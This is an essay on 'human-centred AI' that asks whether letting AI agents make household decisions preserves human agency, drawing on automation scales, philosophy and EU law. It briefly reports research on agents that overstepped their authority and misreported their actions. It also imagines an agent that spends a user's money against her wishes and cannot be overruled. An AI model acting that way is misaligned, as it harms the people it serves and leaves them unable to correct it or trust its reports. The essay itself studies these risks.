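# "Human-Centred" AI and Whether Delegating Decisions to Machines Preserves Human Agency

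## What does it mean to delegate a decision to a machine?

"Human-centred AI" means artificial intelligence that serves people, strengthens them or stays under their control. Governments, companies and researchers with very different outlooks use the phrase, and nearly all of them add that people must stay in charge. Meanwhile, more and more people let software choose what they buy, which bills they dispute and when they change insurer, mostly to save time. Whether they stay in charge when they do this depends on what they give up by delegating a decision. They might give up several different things, which everyday words like "control" don't distinguish between.

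Suppose a woman named Ruth lets an AI agent run her household's shopping, bills and insurance. (An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, such as buying, booking or sending messages.) She connected it to her email, her accounts and a payment card, and gave it brief instructions to keep costs down, buy decent food and never let the insurance lapse. It makes about 300 decisions a month. Most are tiny, like which brand of rice to order, and a couple of dozen concern bills and subscriptions. Occasionally one matters a good deal, such as moving the home insurance to a cheaper company whose policy has a higher excess, the part of any claim that Ruth pays herself. The agent logs every decision, and she may inspect or reverse any of them. Nobody pressured her into this arrangement, and she is happy with it.

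Ruth is fictional, but similar products exist. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the US and Canada in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* reports that about a quarter of Muse's users are active on any given day.

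### Agency, autonomy, control

Delegation means giving another person or a system the authority to decide or act on one's behalf. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) defines a delegate more narrowly, as an agent that takes an action without the person reviewing its choice, so software that proposes a policy and waits for approval is only an adviser. Ruth's arrangement is delegation under either definition.

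Agency is the capacity to act on one's own reasons and so affect what happens. Autonomy is governing one's life by values one accepts as one's own. Control is the power to make a thing go as one intends, and to correct it when it doesn't. Lawyers and philosophers also use a stricter notion, meaningful human control, which requires that some person can answer for the result. Someone who has one of these usually has the others, which is why people use the words interchangeably, but Ruth could have only some of them.

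If she never opens the log, she still has a kind of control, since she could undo any purchase with one tap. She also keeps the capacity to act on her own reasons, but she isn't using it, and her reasons don't affect which rice arrives. Now suppose she approves every item by hand, but follows rules of thrift that her mother drilled into her, which she thinks are mean-spirited and obeys out of guilt. She has about as much control as she could have, but it is much harder to say that she is living by her own values.

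Or suppose Ruth has thought about it and hands the insurance over because she cares far more about evenings with her children. That looks like autonomy, at least on some theories. But if she can't tell a good policy from a bad one, her right to reverse the switch gives her very little control over whether the house has proper cover.

Delegation doesn't have to reduce control, either. If she has the agent buy the same twelve items every Friday, it does all the work but has no decisions left to make.

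### What changes hands

That standing order is the most limited form of delegation, because Ruth has made the decision and the machine only carries it out. Software has done this for decades, and hardly anyone worries about it.

"Keep costs down" is different because it also lets the agent choose the means, including the shop, the brand and when to buy. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unavoidable with AI agents, because people instruct them in ordinary language, which leaves most of the job unspecified. They collected complaints from Reddit users whose agents had handled a task in ways the users did not expect. Some agents had overstepped their authority and some had misreported what they did, and an agent can fail its user in these ways even when it finishes the task.

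People can hand over their ends, meaning what the shopping is for, by degrees, though few would say they had done so. If Ruth doesn't settle whether "decent food" means organic, low in salt or likely to get eaten by a seven-year-old, the agent will settle it by what it buys. An agent can also influence which decisions come up. OpenAI's announcement of 2 December, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026), promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask", for example by catching a rise in the internet bill and looking for a better deal. That is probably welcome, but it means Dots has chosen for Ruth that the internet bill, rather than the car or the gym, needs a decision this week.

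The last thing Ruth can hand over is the decision about when to consult her. It is arguably the most important, because it determines which of the agent's choices she hears about. She keeps this decision if she sets the rule herself ("ask me about anything over £100") and gives it away if the agent judges what is worth her attention. Commercial products are moving towards letting the agent judge. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing its updated Dots as "better at knowing when to follow through and when to check in". OpenAI also describes them as less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* notes that Muse's default setting prompts the user for only some actions.

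People seem to make these distinctions without any theory. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI before to judge nine situations each, drawn from different parts of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and messages than anything to do with health. In their written answers, they often wanted the agent to do a large share of the work while they kept some oversight or the final say. Because the scenarios were imagined, the survey shows what people think they would want, which may differ from what they accept after a few months of using a convenient agent.

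### Deciding who decides

A first-order decision is about the matter itself, such as whether to switch the home insurance. A second-order decision is about who or what should decide, such as whether Ruth, her husband, a broker or an AI agent should make that choice. The 300 decisions a month are first-order. Ruth made perhaps three second-order decisions, all on one evening in spring, when she turned the agent on for shopping, bills and insurance. Since then she has renewed them by not cancelling.

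Greenwood and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which deciding only at the second level can clearly be sensible. In any situation *x* there is a right action, *f\*(x)*, and whoever takes action *a* incurs a loss of (*a* − *f\*(x)*)², so big errors count for much more than small ones. Neither the person nor the machine has complete information about the situation. Situations that look identical to the person form a category. For each category, she compares the machine's expected loss with her own and delegates if the machine's is lower.

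In an invented example, Ruth may need a washing machine and must decide the most she should pay. The right ceiling is £400 when prices are falling and £600 when they are rising, plus £100 if her old machine has already died, and all four combinations are equally likely. Ruth knows whether the old machine has died but nothing about the market. Her best guess is £500 if it still works and £600 if it doesn't, so she is always £100 out, for a squared loss of 10,000. The agent has information about the market but not about the old machine. Its best guess is £450 when prices are falling and £650 when they are rising, so it is always £50 out, for a squared loss of 2,500. Ruth should delegate because the agent's loss is lower, even though it never gets the ceiling exactly right.

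Two features of the model carry over to real households. Ruth delegates by category because she can't tell the purchases where the agent will do badly from those where it will do well. The comparison also counts only how close a choice comes to the right answer. Greenwood and colleagues point out that their model could be extended to include a "control premium", the extra value people place on making a choice themselves. This matters because someone might reasonably prefer to choose her own curtains, even if she chooses badly.

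The distinction also clarifies what Ruth hands over when the agent judges when to consult her. Each time it asks her or goes ahead, it makes a second-order decision about who decides. It makes several of these a day, and Ruth's one evening in spring covers them only as a group, not individually.

### Ten levels of automation

Long before consumer agents existed, engineers needed a way to grade how much of a decision people delegate to a machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the classic ten-step scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made it standard. Here is the scale applied to the renewal of Ruth's home insurance.

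| Level | What the machine does | Ruth's insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | She finds and buys a policy herself |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | It lists every policy on sale |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shortlists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends one |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It buys the policy once she says yes |
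| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It buys on Friday unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It buys, then messages her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It buys, and the log shows this if she looks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | It buys, and messages her if it rates the change as important |
| 10 | Acts and disregards the person | It buys, and she has no say |

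Ruth's arrangement sits at level 8, or at level 9 where the agent can choose whether to flag something. OpenAI's shopping arrangement is at level 5, because its announcement says users review and approve every purchase a Dot makes through the company's payment wallet. Muse is harder to place because Meta, according to Engadget, says the agent asks before sensitive actions such as purchases, but the default setting allows some other actions without a prompt.

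In the 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed applying the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. If Ruth were more cautious, she could have her agent collect and compare every policy on the market, which is near the top of the scale for gathering and analysing, but keep the selection at level 4. They also observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Ruth's task is now to supervise the agent instead of shopping for a policy herself, and she may or may not be doing that.

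The scale leaves out some of what matters in Ruth's case. It includes a level where the person can veto an action before the machine takes it, but none where they can reverse it afterwards, which is the power Ruth has. It also ranks systems by who selects and who acts, but not by who set the goals, so an agent following Ruth's idea of decent food and one following a supermarket's could both be at level 8.

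### Doctors, lawyers and members of parliament

People delegated important decisions long before there were machines. A surgeon decides what to do about unexpected findings while the patient is under anaesthetic and can't be consulted. A client tells her lawyer whether she wants to settle or fight, and the lawyer works out how. Voters hand over more than patients or clients do. Their representative may vote against their wishes on questions of basic values, and they can't reverse the vote, only replace the representative some years later. Most people think patients and clients still run their own lives. Whether voters do is more disputed, and Rousseau thought the English were free only while they were electing their parliament.

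By these standards, Ruth is in a good position. Her agent has an undo button, which a surgeon cannot offer, and she could dismiss the agent tonight. So how does delegating to a machine differ from delegating to a person?

A lawyer owes her client a duty of loyalty and can lose her licence for secretly serving somebody else. Ruth's agent comes from a company with other customers. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that shopping is the most common use of Muse, at an average of $200 a purchase, and that Meta plans to charge businesses fees on the transactions the agent handles. This plan is not evidence that Muse steers anyone towards the businesses that pay, and insurance brokers also earn commission. But Wheeler and colleagues are right that an agent can be competent and still work towards its provider's commercial goals, and Ruth has no professional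 body to complain to.

A human delegate also has a character and training that nobody, including the client, chose in detail. Greenwood and colleagues point out that a company can design an agent more finely than anyone can design a person. In their example, the designer of a flight-booking agent notices that nobody uses it for business trips and retunes it for holidays, even if that makes it worse at business travel. Users' choices about what to delegate therefore affect how the agent is designed, which in turn affects what it makes sense to delegate to it.

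The number of decisions also makes a machine harder to supervise. A solicitor handles a few matters for each client and telephones about the awkward ones. If Ruth spent two minutes checking each of her 300 decisions, it would take ten hours a month, roughly the time she meant to save. She also can't count on noticing the bad ones. Mittal and colleagues showed examples of agent failures to 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe kinds as the hardest to notice. Economists have long studied a similar difficulty with hired people, called the principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the work knows more about it than the person paying for it.

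The controls can also be crude. Users can see what a Dot is working on and stop its tasks, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, they can't delete individual memories. To clear anything it has retained, they have to delete the whole Dot.

Ruth knows all this, more or less, and she would set the agent up again. Last month the agent made 300 decisions about her money, food and house, and she looked at none of them. If she chose the arrangement and likes it, is she still deciding?

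## What do people mean by "human-centred AI"?

Computer scientists, designers, lawyers and marketing departments have all adopted the phrase "human-centred AI" and given it different meanings. The company that sells Ruth her agent could call it human-centred, and Ruth would probably agree, since it does what she wants and she can switch it off whenever she likes. A critic could say it isn't, because she hasn't chosen even a bag of rice in weeks, and both would be using the phrase correctly.

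### From symbiosis to research programme

The idea of human-centred AI is older than the phrase. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by hunting for data or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do that work while people set the goals, chose the criteria and judged the results. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a research plan, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, for making people better at understanding and solving complex problems. By Licklider's standard, Ruth has done only part of her share, because she set rough goals and left the machine to choose the criteria and judge the results.

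Designers in the 1980s had a more modest concern, which was whether ordinary people could use their products at all. Their approach became known as human-centred design, and it has an international standard, ISO 9241-210. The 2019 edition describes a way of making systems "usable and useful" by focusing on users, their needs and their requirements. Designers who follow it study the people who will use a product, test early versions with them and change what doesn't work. The standard is mostly about how to design a product, and much less about whether the product is worth having, so a slot machine developed through careful user research could arguably comply.

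Researchers began applying both traditions to AI in earnest in about 2019, the year Stanford University opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI. Governments and international bodies began using the term "human-centric" around the same time. In *We're only human after all*, Ryan (2024) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for human-centred AI and found 1,657 results, most from 2019 or later. He also counted at least 27 universities with a laboratory or institute devoted to the subject.

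### Shneiderman's two axes

On the ten-level scale of automation, more automation always means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected to this trade-off in a 2020 paper that became the best-known statement of human-centred AI. He put automation and human control on separate axes. A mousetrap is low on both, a piano is high on control and low on automation, and an airbag is the reverse, because nobody could react fast enough to set it off by hand. Shneiderman wanted engineers to aim for systems that are high on both.

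One of Shneiderman's examples is the smartphone camera, where the software handles focus, aperture and stabilisation while the user controls framing, zoom and timing (San Martín, 2025, *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*). Shneiderman also holds that AI should amplify human abilities instead of imitating them, and should be a subordinate part of a process that people direct.

He is surely right that automation and control can increase together. Most people can get closer to the picture they want with a phone than with a manual camera. But the camera is a favourable example, because the photographer is there when the phone takes the picture, sees the result a second later, and usually cares a lot about framing and very little about aperture. Ruth isn't there when the agent buys, and if it buys a bad insurance policy, she may not find out until her kitchen floods two years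 later. She also can't easily say in advance which parts of the choice she would care about, since that depends on what the agent finds.

Control also takes time, and Ruth has an agent to save time. A defender of the two axes would answer that good design makes control quick, for example with a spending cap or a weekly message listing the five biggest changes. That would help Ruth a good deal, but it would still leave open whether control counts when nobody uses it. If Ruth never presses the undo button, her agent is high on both axes only if having the button is enough for control. Otherwise it is low on control.

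The two axes also describe only a person's control over a tool she is already using, not the second-order decision about whether to use it. San Martín reports a survey of 50 translators in the United States by the translation scholar Miguel Jiménez-Crespo. The translators expected to lose their say over how AI enters their work, and they blamed agencies and clients for imposing it more than they blamed the technology. A translator could have full control over a tool that she never agreed to use. Ruth is better off in this respect because nobody made her sign up.

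### Five senses, three agents

The phrase now has at least five senses. Human-centred AI may be AI that

- designers built around its users' needs,
- augments people instead of replacing them,
- respects human values and rights,
- stays under human control, or
- benefits people.

Writers often mix several meanings of "human-centred AI". IBM's definition, quoted by Guest (2026) in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, covers augmentation, control, human needs, fairness and privacy in two sentences. Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, found two broad usages. Designers mostly mean that a product suits the people who use it, while governments use the term to combine ethical principles and human rights. According to *What is critical for human-centered AI at work?*, a literature review by Wilkens and colleagues found five co-existing views even within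 the narrower field of AI at work. For instance, some writers were mainly concerned with protecting workers, and others with developing their potential.

A system can easily be human-centred in one sense but not in another, as two hypothetical alternatives to Ruth's agent show. The Adviser finds three options for every purchase, explains them well and waits for Ruth to choose. The Steward buys whatever it calculates is best for the household. It is right more often than Ruth or the other two systems, but she cannot overrule it.

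| Sense | Ruth's agent | The Adviser | The Steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built around users' needs | Yes, she wanted her evenings back | Poorly, since she still spends them choosing | Yes, if all she needs is time |
| Augments, doesn't replace | No, it does the choosing | Yes | No |
| Respects values and rights | Unclear, as it reads email from people who never agreed to that | Mostly, if it reads only what she gives it | No, it spends her money against her wishes |
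| Under human control | She could reverse anything but never looks | Yes | No |
| Benefits people | Probably, in money and time | A little | Possibly the most |

The Adviser does well on augmentation and control, but it takes up the free time Ruth wanted an agent to give her. The Steward may leave her richest, but she doesn't control it. Each manufacturer could truthfully call its product "human-centred".

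Guest also finds that some researchers use the phrase to mean AI that performs at a human level, or the study of AI with methods from psychology. These uses have little to do with serving people. For example, an agent could score as well as a professional shopper on a test while working entirely for a supermarket.

### Could AI be anything else?

Some critics think the phrase draws no real distinction, because people are always at the centre of AI. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, considers any relationship AI if a device appears to do some of a person's cognitive work. Her examples include the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-uppers" who used to wake people for work. On this view, all AI involves a human, and what matters is how the relationship affects that person's thinking.

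Guest distinguishes three effects a device can have on the person using it. In replacement, the device does the work and the person's abilities stay as they were, which she regards as neutral. Enhancement is beneficial, and typically the person gains a skill. Displacement is harmful, because the person loses a skill or never acquires it.

Her main example is adding two numbers on a calculator. The user has to know which numbers to add, that addition is the right operation and which buttons to press, and the machine does the rest. If the user is a child who recognises the symbols but hasn't learned to add, the calculator lets them avoid learning. This is displacement, and it is why schools keep calculators away from young children. When the numbers are too big for the display, an adult who can add will split the sum into parts or finish it on paper, but the child will need someone else to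 do it.

For that adult, the calculator saves time and takes away almost nothing, except perhaps some skill at long division. Guest classifies this use inconsistently, as probably enhancement in one passage, neutral overall in another, and replacement in a table in the 2025 preprint of her paper. Replacement fits her own criteria best, because the adult gets answers faster but learns nothing new, whereas people who train on an abacus get better at mental arithmetic.

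The calculator is identical in both cases and only the user differs. Similarly, an agent that renews Ruth's insurance policy is like the adult's calculator if she spent ten years as an insurance broker, but closer to the child's if she has never compared two policies. Whether the agent is human-centred, in the sense of leaving her abilities intact, therefore depends on Ruth as well as the agent.

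Guest also complains that the phrase hides the people AI systems depend on, including programmers and badly paid workers who label data and correct outputs, many of them in poorer countries. When a company says its shopping agent puts people first, it means customers like Ruth and rarely the contractor who labelled thousands of receipts.

The best reply to Guest is that involving people is different from serving them. A sweatshop depends on people too, and nobody would call it worker-centred. Her claim that "all AI is human-centred" follows from her definition of AI, which includes human thinking, so it doesn't refute people who use the phrase to mean that AI should benefit its users. Guest would probably accept much of this, since she asks the field to recognise displacement and act on it, which presupposes that some AI is better for people than other AI. Her verdicts on recent systems are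 harder to defend. She classes large language models that write essays as displacement in every case, and does the same for image generators compared with artists. But her verdict on the calculator depended on who was using it, and a novelist who asks a chatbot to find the dull paragraphs in a finished draft seems closer to the adult with a calculator than to the child.

Ryan reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He read 20 texts on human-centred AI alongside *The Order of Things* (1966), in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that "man", as both the investigator and the thing under investigation, is a recent invention that dates from around 1800 and may not last. Ryan disputes five assumptions that he finds in the texts:

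- merging people with AI is desirable and unproblematic;
- people are not at the centre of AI now;
- they should be;
- AI is the next step in continuous human progress;
- more human control will reduce harm.

Ryan thinks advocates of human-centred AI are attacking a straw man, because people already build AI for human purposes and he can find nobody who professes to be "machine-centred". He also finds it ironic that Shneiderman calls for a "second Copernican revolution" to put people back at the centre, since Copernicus is famous for moving them out of it. If advocates say only that current values aren't human *enough*, they need an account of human nature to judge those values by. Ryan, following Foucault, thinks any such account will mistake the values of one time and place for everybody's.

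But people can design in a machine-centred way without professing to. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, describes how engineers relied on selecting and training operators to suit the machine before the Second World War, and altered the machine to suit the operator after it. San Martín mentions the researcher Joss Moorkens's term "digital Taylorism" for translation work that managers split into small units to automate as much as possible, which makes the translators "cogs in a large machine". Whether the person or the machine has to adapt is a fairly ordinary factual question that can be answered without a theory of human nature.

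Taylor, O'Dell and Murphy also maintain that AI has always been human-centric. In *Human-centric AI* (2024), they therefore ask designers to name the particular communities whose values a system should follow. They propose two frameworks for doing this. One is Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others. The other is "maximum feasible participation", a requirement in American anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s that poor residents help run them.

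### Which human?

Putting humans at the centre of AI requires some account of what a human is, and several critics think advocates have given a poor one or assumed one without noticing. Ryan worries about texts that describe merging people with AI, using terms such as symbiosis and "power steering for the brain". If the enhanced person becomes the standard, those who can't or won't use AI may come to count for less, and Ryan points out that people have often justified cruelty by classing others as less than human. This worry is far removed from a shopping agent, and the modest reply is that someone who uses a comparison table is no more a hybrid than someone who wears glasses. But the pressure to join in is real. Ryan quotes one of the texts, by the computer scientist Albrecht Schmidt, as saying that "Opting out is like putting your head in the sand", an odd claim in writing that is supposed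 to protect people's power to choose.

*Making sense of the 'Human' in human‑centered AI* (2025) identifies five features in how the leading texts describe the human. Universalism is the assumption that people are the same everywhere. Individualism means considering each person separately, as Ruth's agent does when it optimises for her account and ignores her husband. Instrumentalism means seeing everything, including AI, as a means to an end. Psychologism reduces a person to what goes on in her mind, such as preferences, trust and satisfaction. Exceptionalism sets humans apart from and above everything else. The paper challenges this picture by drawing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw human existence as essentially political. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she argues that people show who they are by speaking and acting among others who differ from them. A user alone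 with an app isn't doing this, even if she is satisfied with it.

Individual users have a good reply to the Arendtian point. Arendt sharply separated politics from the household, where she thought people deal with the necessities of life. On her view, Ruth loses nothing distinctively human when software orders the rice. Some universalism is also worth keeping, because the idea that everyone has the same basic rights depends on it. The Arendtian point is much stronger when the choice isn't private, as when a council hands its housing list to software and tenants can give feedback on the app but have no say over the rules.

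Braun and Meacham (2024), in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, want a broader view of the human, and they take it from Jean-François Lyotard, another French philosopher. Lyotard used "inhuman" for the pressure of a system that cares only about efficiency, but also for something in people themselves that such a system can't absorb, like the helplessness and open future of a small child. Braun and Meacham pick out performativity, vulnerability and novelty as the dimensions that discussions of human-centred AI should include, and connect them to whether people are believed and recognised by others. (Performativity, in Lyotard's best-known book, is the habit of judging everything by how efficiently it performs.)

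For an engineer designing a household agent, vulnerability might mean planning for the month when Ruth is ill and can't check anything, instead of assuming an alert customer. Novelty might mean leaving room for her to change. An agent that learns what "decent food" means from last year's receipts will keep buying for her family as it was then, even if its needs have changed. These are useful design ideas, though a good designer might reach them without Lyotard. Braun and Meacham offer their proposal as a richer version of human-centred AI.

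In the abstract of her talk to the British Sociological Association (BSA, *Dismantling Human-Centred AI*, 2025), Tanja Kubes, a researcher at Freie Universität Berlin, calls the field Eurocentric in what it counts as knowledge, androcentric (built around men) in how it designs, and anthropocentric in whose interests it considers. She blames this largely on the commercial drive for efficiency and market value. In the abstract of a paper proposing a Feminist AI Framework, she describes human-centred AI as "largely reactive", meaning that developers respond to harms such as biased outputs but leave the structural causes alone. Ryan makes a related point about writers who want to "decolonise" AI by putting humans at the centre. He thinks the rational, progress-minded human they have in mind is itself a Western idea.

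The charge of being reactive describes much corporate practice well, but it is a weaker argument against the goal, because correcting a biased output helps the person it would have harmed, even if more remains to be done. Kubes also says that her framework expands existing approaches. Her objections, and Ryan's about the West, can be read as complaints that human-centred AI has so far been centred on too few people. That is a reason to specify which people a developer consulted, as Taylor and colleagues also ask.

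### Progress and control

Finally, Ryan criticises the beliefs in progress and control. Many of the texts present AI as the latest in a series of tools that have improved human life. Following Foucault, Ryan answers that history has breaks and reversals as well as advances, and he lists technologies that people came to regret, including DDT and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer. But people can want AI to stay under human control without thinking that it will make things better, and those who insist on an off switch are, if anything, admitting that it may not.

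Ryan finds the case for human control inconsistent, because advocates blame AI bias on the people who supplied the data, wrote the software or misread the results, and then prescribe more human involvement as the cure. But the same objection would count against human editors, whom publishers employ to catch authors' mistakes because an editor is a different person with a different job. Whether reviewers of AI systems catch errors is a question for experiments. Ryan's better argument is that much of the harm comes from sorting people into categories at all. If Ruth's agent has filed her as a "budget family" and shows her only offers for that category, a human reviewer who checks that each offer suits a budget family will find nothing wrong.

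### Animals and the environment

Ryan ends by asking whether anyone needs a more human-centred approach to anything, given the harm that putting humans first has done to the climate and to other species. Kubes makes the same criticism, adding that the ecological damage from AI affects marginalised communities as well as non-human life. AI that satisfies its users still consumes electricity and water in data centres.

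Defenders can say they do care about this. San Martín, for example, counts AI's environmental impact among the concerns of a human-centred approach. Defenders can also say that people need a habitable planet, but that argument protects rivers and hens only as far as people need them.

A better answer separates who decides from whose interests count. Ruth can tell her agent never to buy eggs from caged hens. The agent is then under human control and serves the hens as well as her family. Human control doesn't require her to be selfish, and the hens couldn't supervise the agent themselves. So the charge of anthropocentrism has little force against human-centred AI in the sense of AI under human control. It does count against defining human-centred AI only as AI that benefits people, because by that definition an agent becomes more human-centred when it saves Ruth 40p a week by switching to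 caged eggs.

Moving humans out of the centre also has risks. In *Humanism strikes back?*, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) observe that posthumanists, who want an ethics that doesn't revolve around the human, seem to have welcomed AI's power to unsettle traditional ideas about humanity. Cadman and colleagues warn that this enthusiasm could promote technologies that extend human domination instead of limiting it.

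### A claim that could turn out false

The hardest criticism to answer is that the phrase "human-centred AI" commits nobody to anything. Sigfrids and colleagues say that without a settled definition it has little practical value for governing AI and risks becoming "ethics washing", in which organisations cite principles and carry on as before. Ryan calls this "human-washing" and argues that the name also discourages opposition, because anyone who rejects human-centred AI sounds like a misanthrope.

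Anyone who calls an AI system human-centred should say enough for others to check the claim. They need to say which sense of the term they mean and which people they have in mind, because Ruth, her husband and the contractor who labelled the receipts may fare quite differently. If the claim is about skill, they also need to say what those people could do beforehand, as the calculator example shows. If they claim the system is better for people, they need to say what it is better than. Ruth's agent may choose a better policy than she would have chosen when tired on a Sunday night, but a worse one than a decent broker would. They also need to name a result that would prove them wrong.

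Suppose the company behind Ruth's agent claimed that its customers stay in control of their insurance. Nobody could test that claim as stated. A testable version would be that, among customers whose home insurance the agent switched in the past six months, at least 80 per cent can name their new insurer and their excess, and at least 95 per cent of those who tried to reverse a switch managed it within five minutes. These thresholds are invented and open to dispute, but a consumer group could ring 500 customers to check the claim. It could separately test whether customers benefit by comparing their cover with that of similar households who chose for themselves. If only 40 per cent could name their insurer, the company might still be entitled to say that its agent saves people money, but it would have to stop saying that they are in control.

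## What do laws, international principles and AI companies promise under the name "human-centric"?

Most documents that promise human-centric AI are not legally binding. The European Union has two binding laws that bear on the subject, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, and the Council of Europe has a treaty that binds any state that ratifies it. The rest are companies' descriptions of how they want their products to behave, or recommendations to governments. Chinese state documents use a similar phrase with a separate history.

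These texts were mostly written for cases where a bank, an employer or a public office uses AI to decide something about somebody else. Ruth gladly uses it to make decisions for herself. Most of the texts fit her case badly, but UNESCO's addresses it directly.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the EU's vocabulary comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group advising the European Commission published in April 2019. The first of the group's seven requirements was "human agency and oversight". In a passage that Sigfrids and colleagues quote, the group defined human-centric AI as an approach that keeps human values central "by ensuring respect for fundamental rights". It also described three ways for people to oversee a system:

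- With a human in the loop, somebody can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- With a human on the loop, somebody can intervene while engineers are designing the system, and monitors it once it is running.
- With a human in command, somebody oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and economic effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

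Ruth isn't in the loop. Strictly, she isn't on it either, because she had no part in the design and doesn't monitor anything. She is closest to being in command, which is largely a matter of making the second-order decision. She chose to use the agent and can stop, although she could hardly oversee its effect on the local shops.

The group thought that keeping a human in the loop for every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, and it asked for more testing and stricter governance where people could oversee less. An agent could therefore make 300 decisions a month that nobody reads and still count as human-centric under the EU's founding definition, if its maker had tested it thoroughly.

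Sigfrids and colleagues object to this approach because fundamental rights are a minimum, and respecting them doesn't guarantee that people's lives go well. They also object that calling citizens "users", a term borrowed from design, leaves out their part in collective decisions, such as whether a public service should use AI at all. The second objection seems a little unfair to the expert group, whose idea of being in command covered social effects and the choice not to use a system. But the group never said who should be in command when a council, its software supplier and its tenants disagree.

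### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The purpose of the EU's 2024 AI Act, under Article 1, is to improve the internal market and promote the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. EU lawmakers want people to use more AI, so this clause offers no ground for objecting to delegating decisions to AI as such. It imposes no duties by itself, though judges may use it to interpret the articles that do.

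Most of the demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control, or as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Article 14 requires whoever builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name. If a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

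Article 26 then requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (Small firms pay the lower figure.)

These rules give the overseer powers but do not specify how often she must use them. An official who has a stop button, knows about automation bias and still accepts every recommendation for a year might be working within a lawful system.

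The high-risk duties have also been delayed. The rules for sensitive uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The EU's 2026 amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. As of December 2026, the best-known legal promise of human oversight of AI therefore doesn't bind anybody yet. The Act's ban on AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's choices and cause significant harm has applied since February 2025.

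Article 14 wouldn't help Ruth even if it applied today and she lived in Dublin, because the high-risk list includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not home insurance. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. The law will require a stop button in AI that recruiters use to sort CVs, but Ruth has one because her agent's maker chose to provide it.

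### Article 22 and the credit score

The GDPR is older and applies now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The consent exception is the closest thing in EU law to a rule about willing delegation. A person can agree to let a machine decide, but the organisation must still let her ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under the GDPR's general rules, she must also be free to refuse consent, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

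In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but it wouldn't disclose how it weighted the information, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe the woman no explanation and the lender wouldn't have one to give.

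The ruling makes it harder to escape the law by having a clerk press "approve" at the end of the process. The court's test is what determines the outcome, which is better than asking whether a human was present. If a court applied the same reasoning to Ruth, her tapping "yes" to each purchase would be weak evidence that she had chosen it.

But Article 22 doesn't fit Ruth's own agent well. It would plainly cover an insurer whose software turned her down. When her agent accepts a policy on her behalf, it is less clear that she is "subject to" a decision, or that the agent's maker is the organisation making it. The remedy doesn't suit her either, because it requires someone on the organisation's staff to intervene, when the person missing from Ruth's insurance decisions is Ruth herself. Britain, where she lives, has also loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps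 the safeguards but limits the general restriction to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### From "determination" to "oversight"

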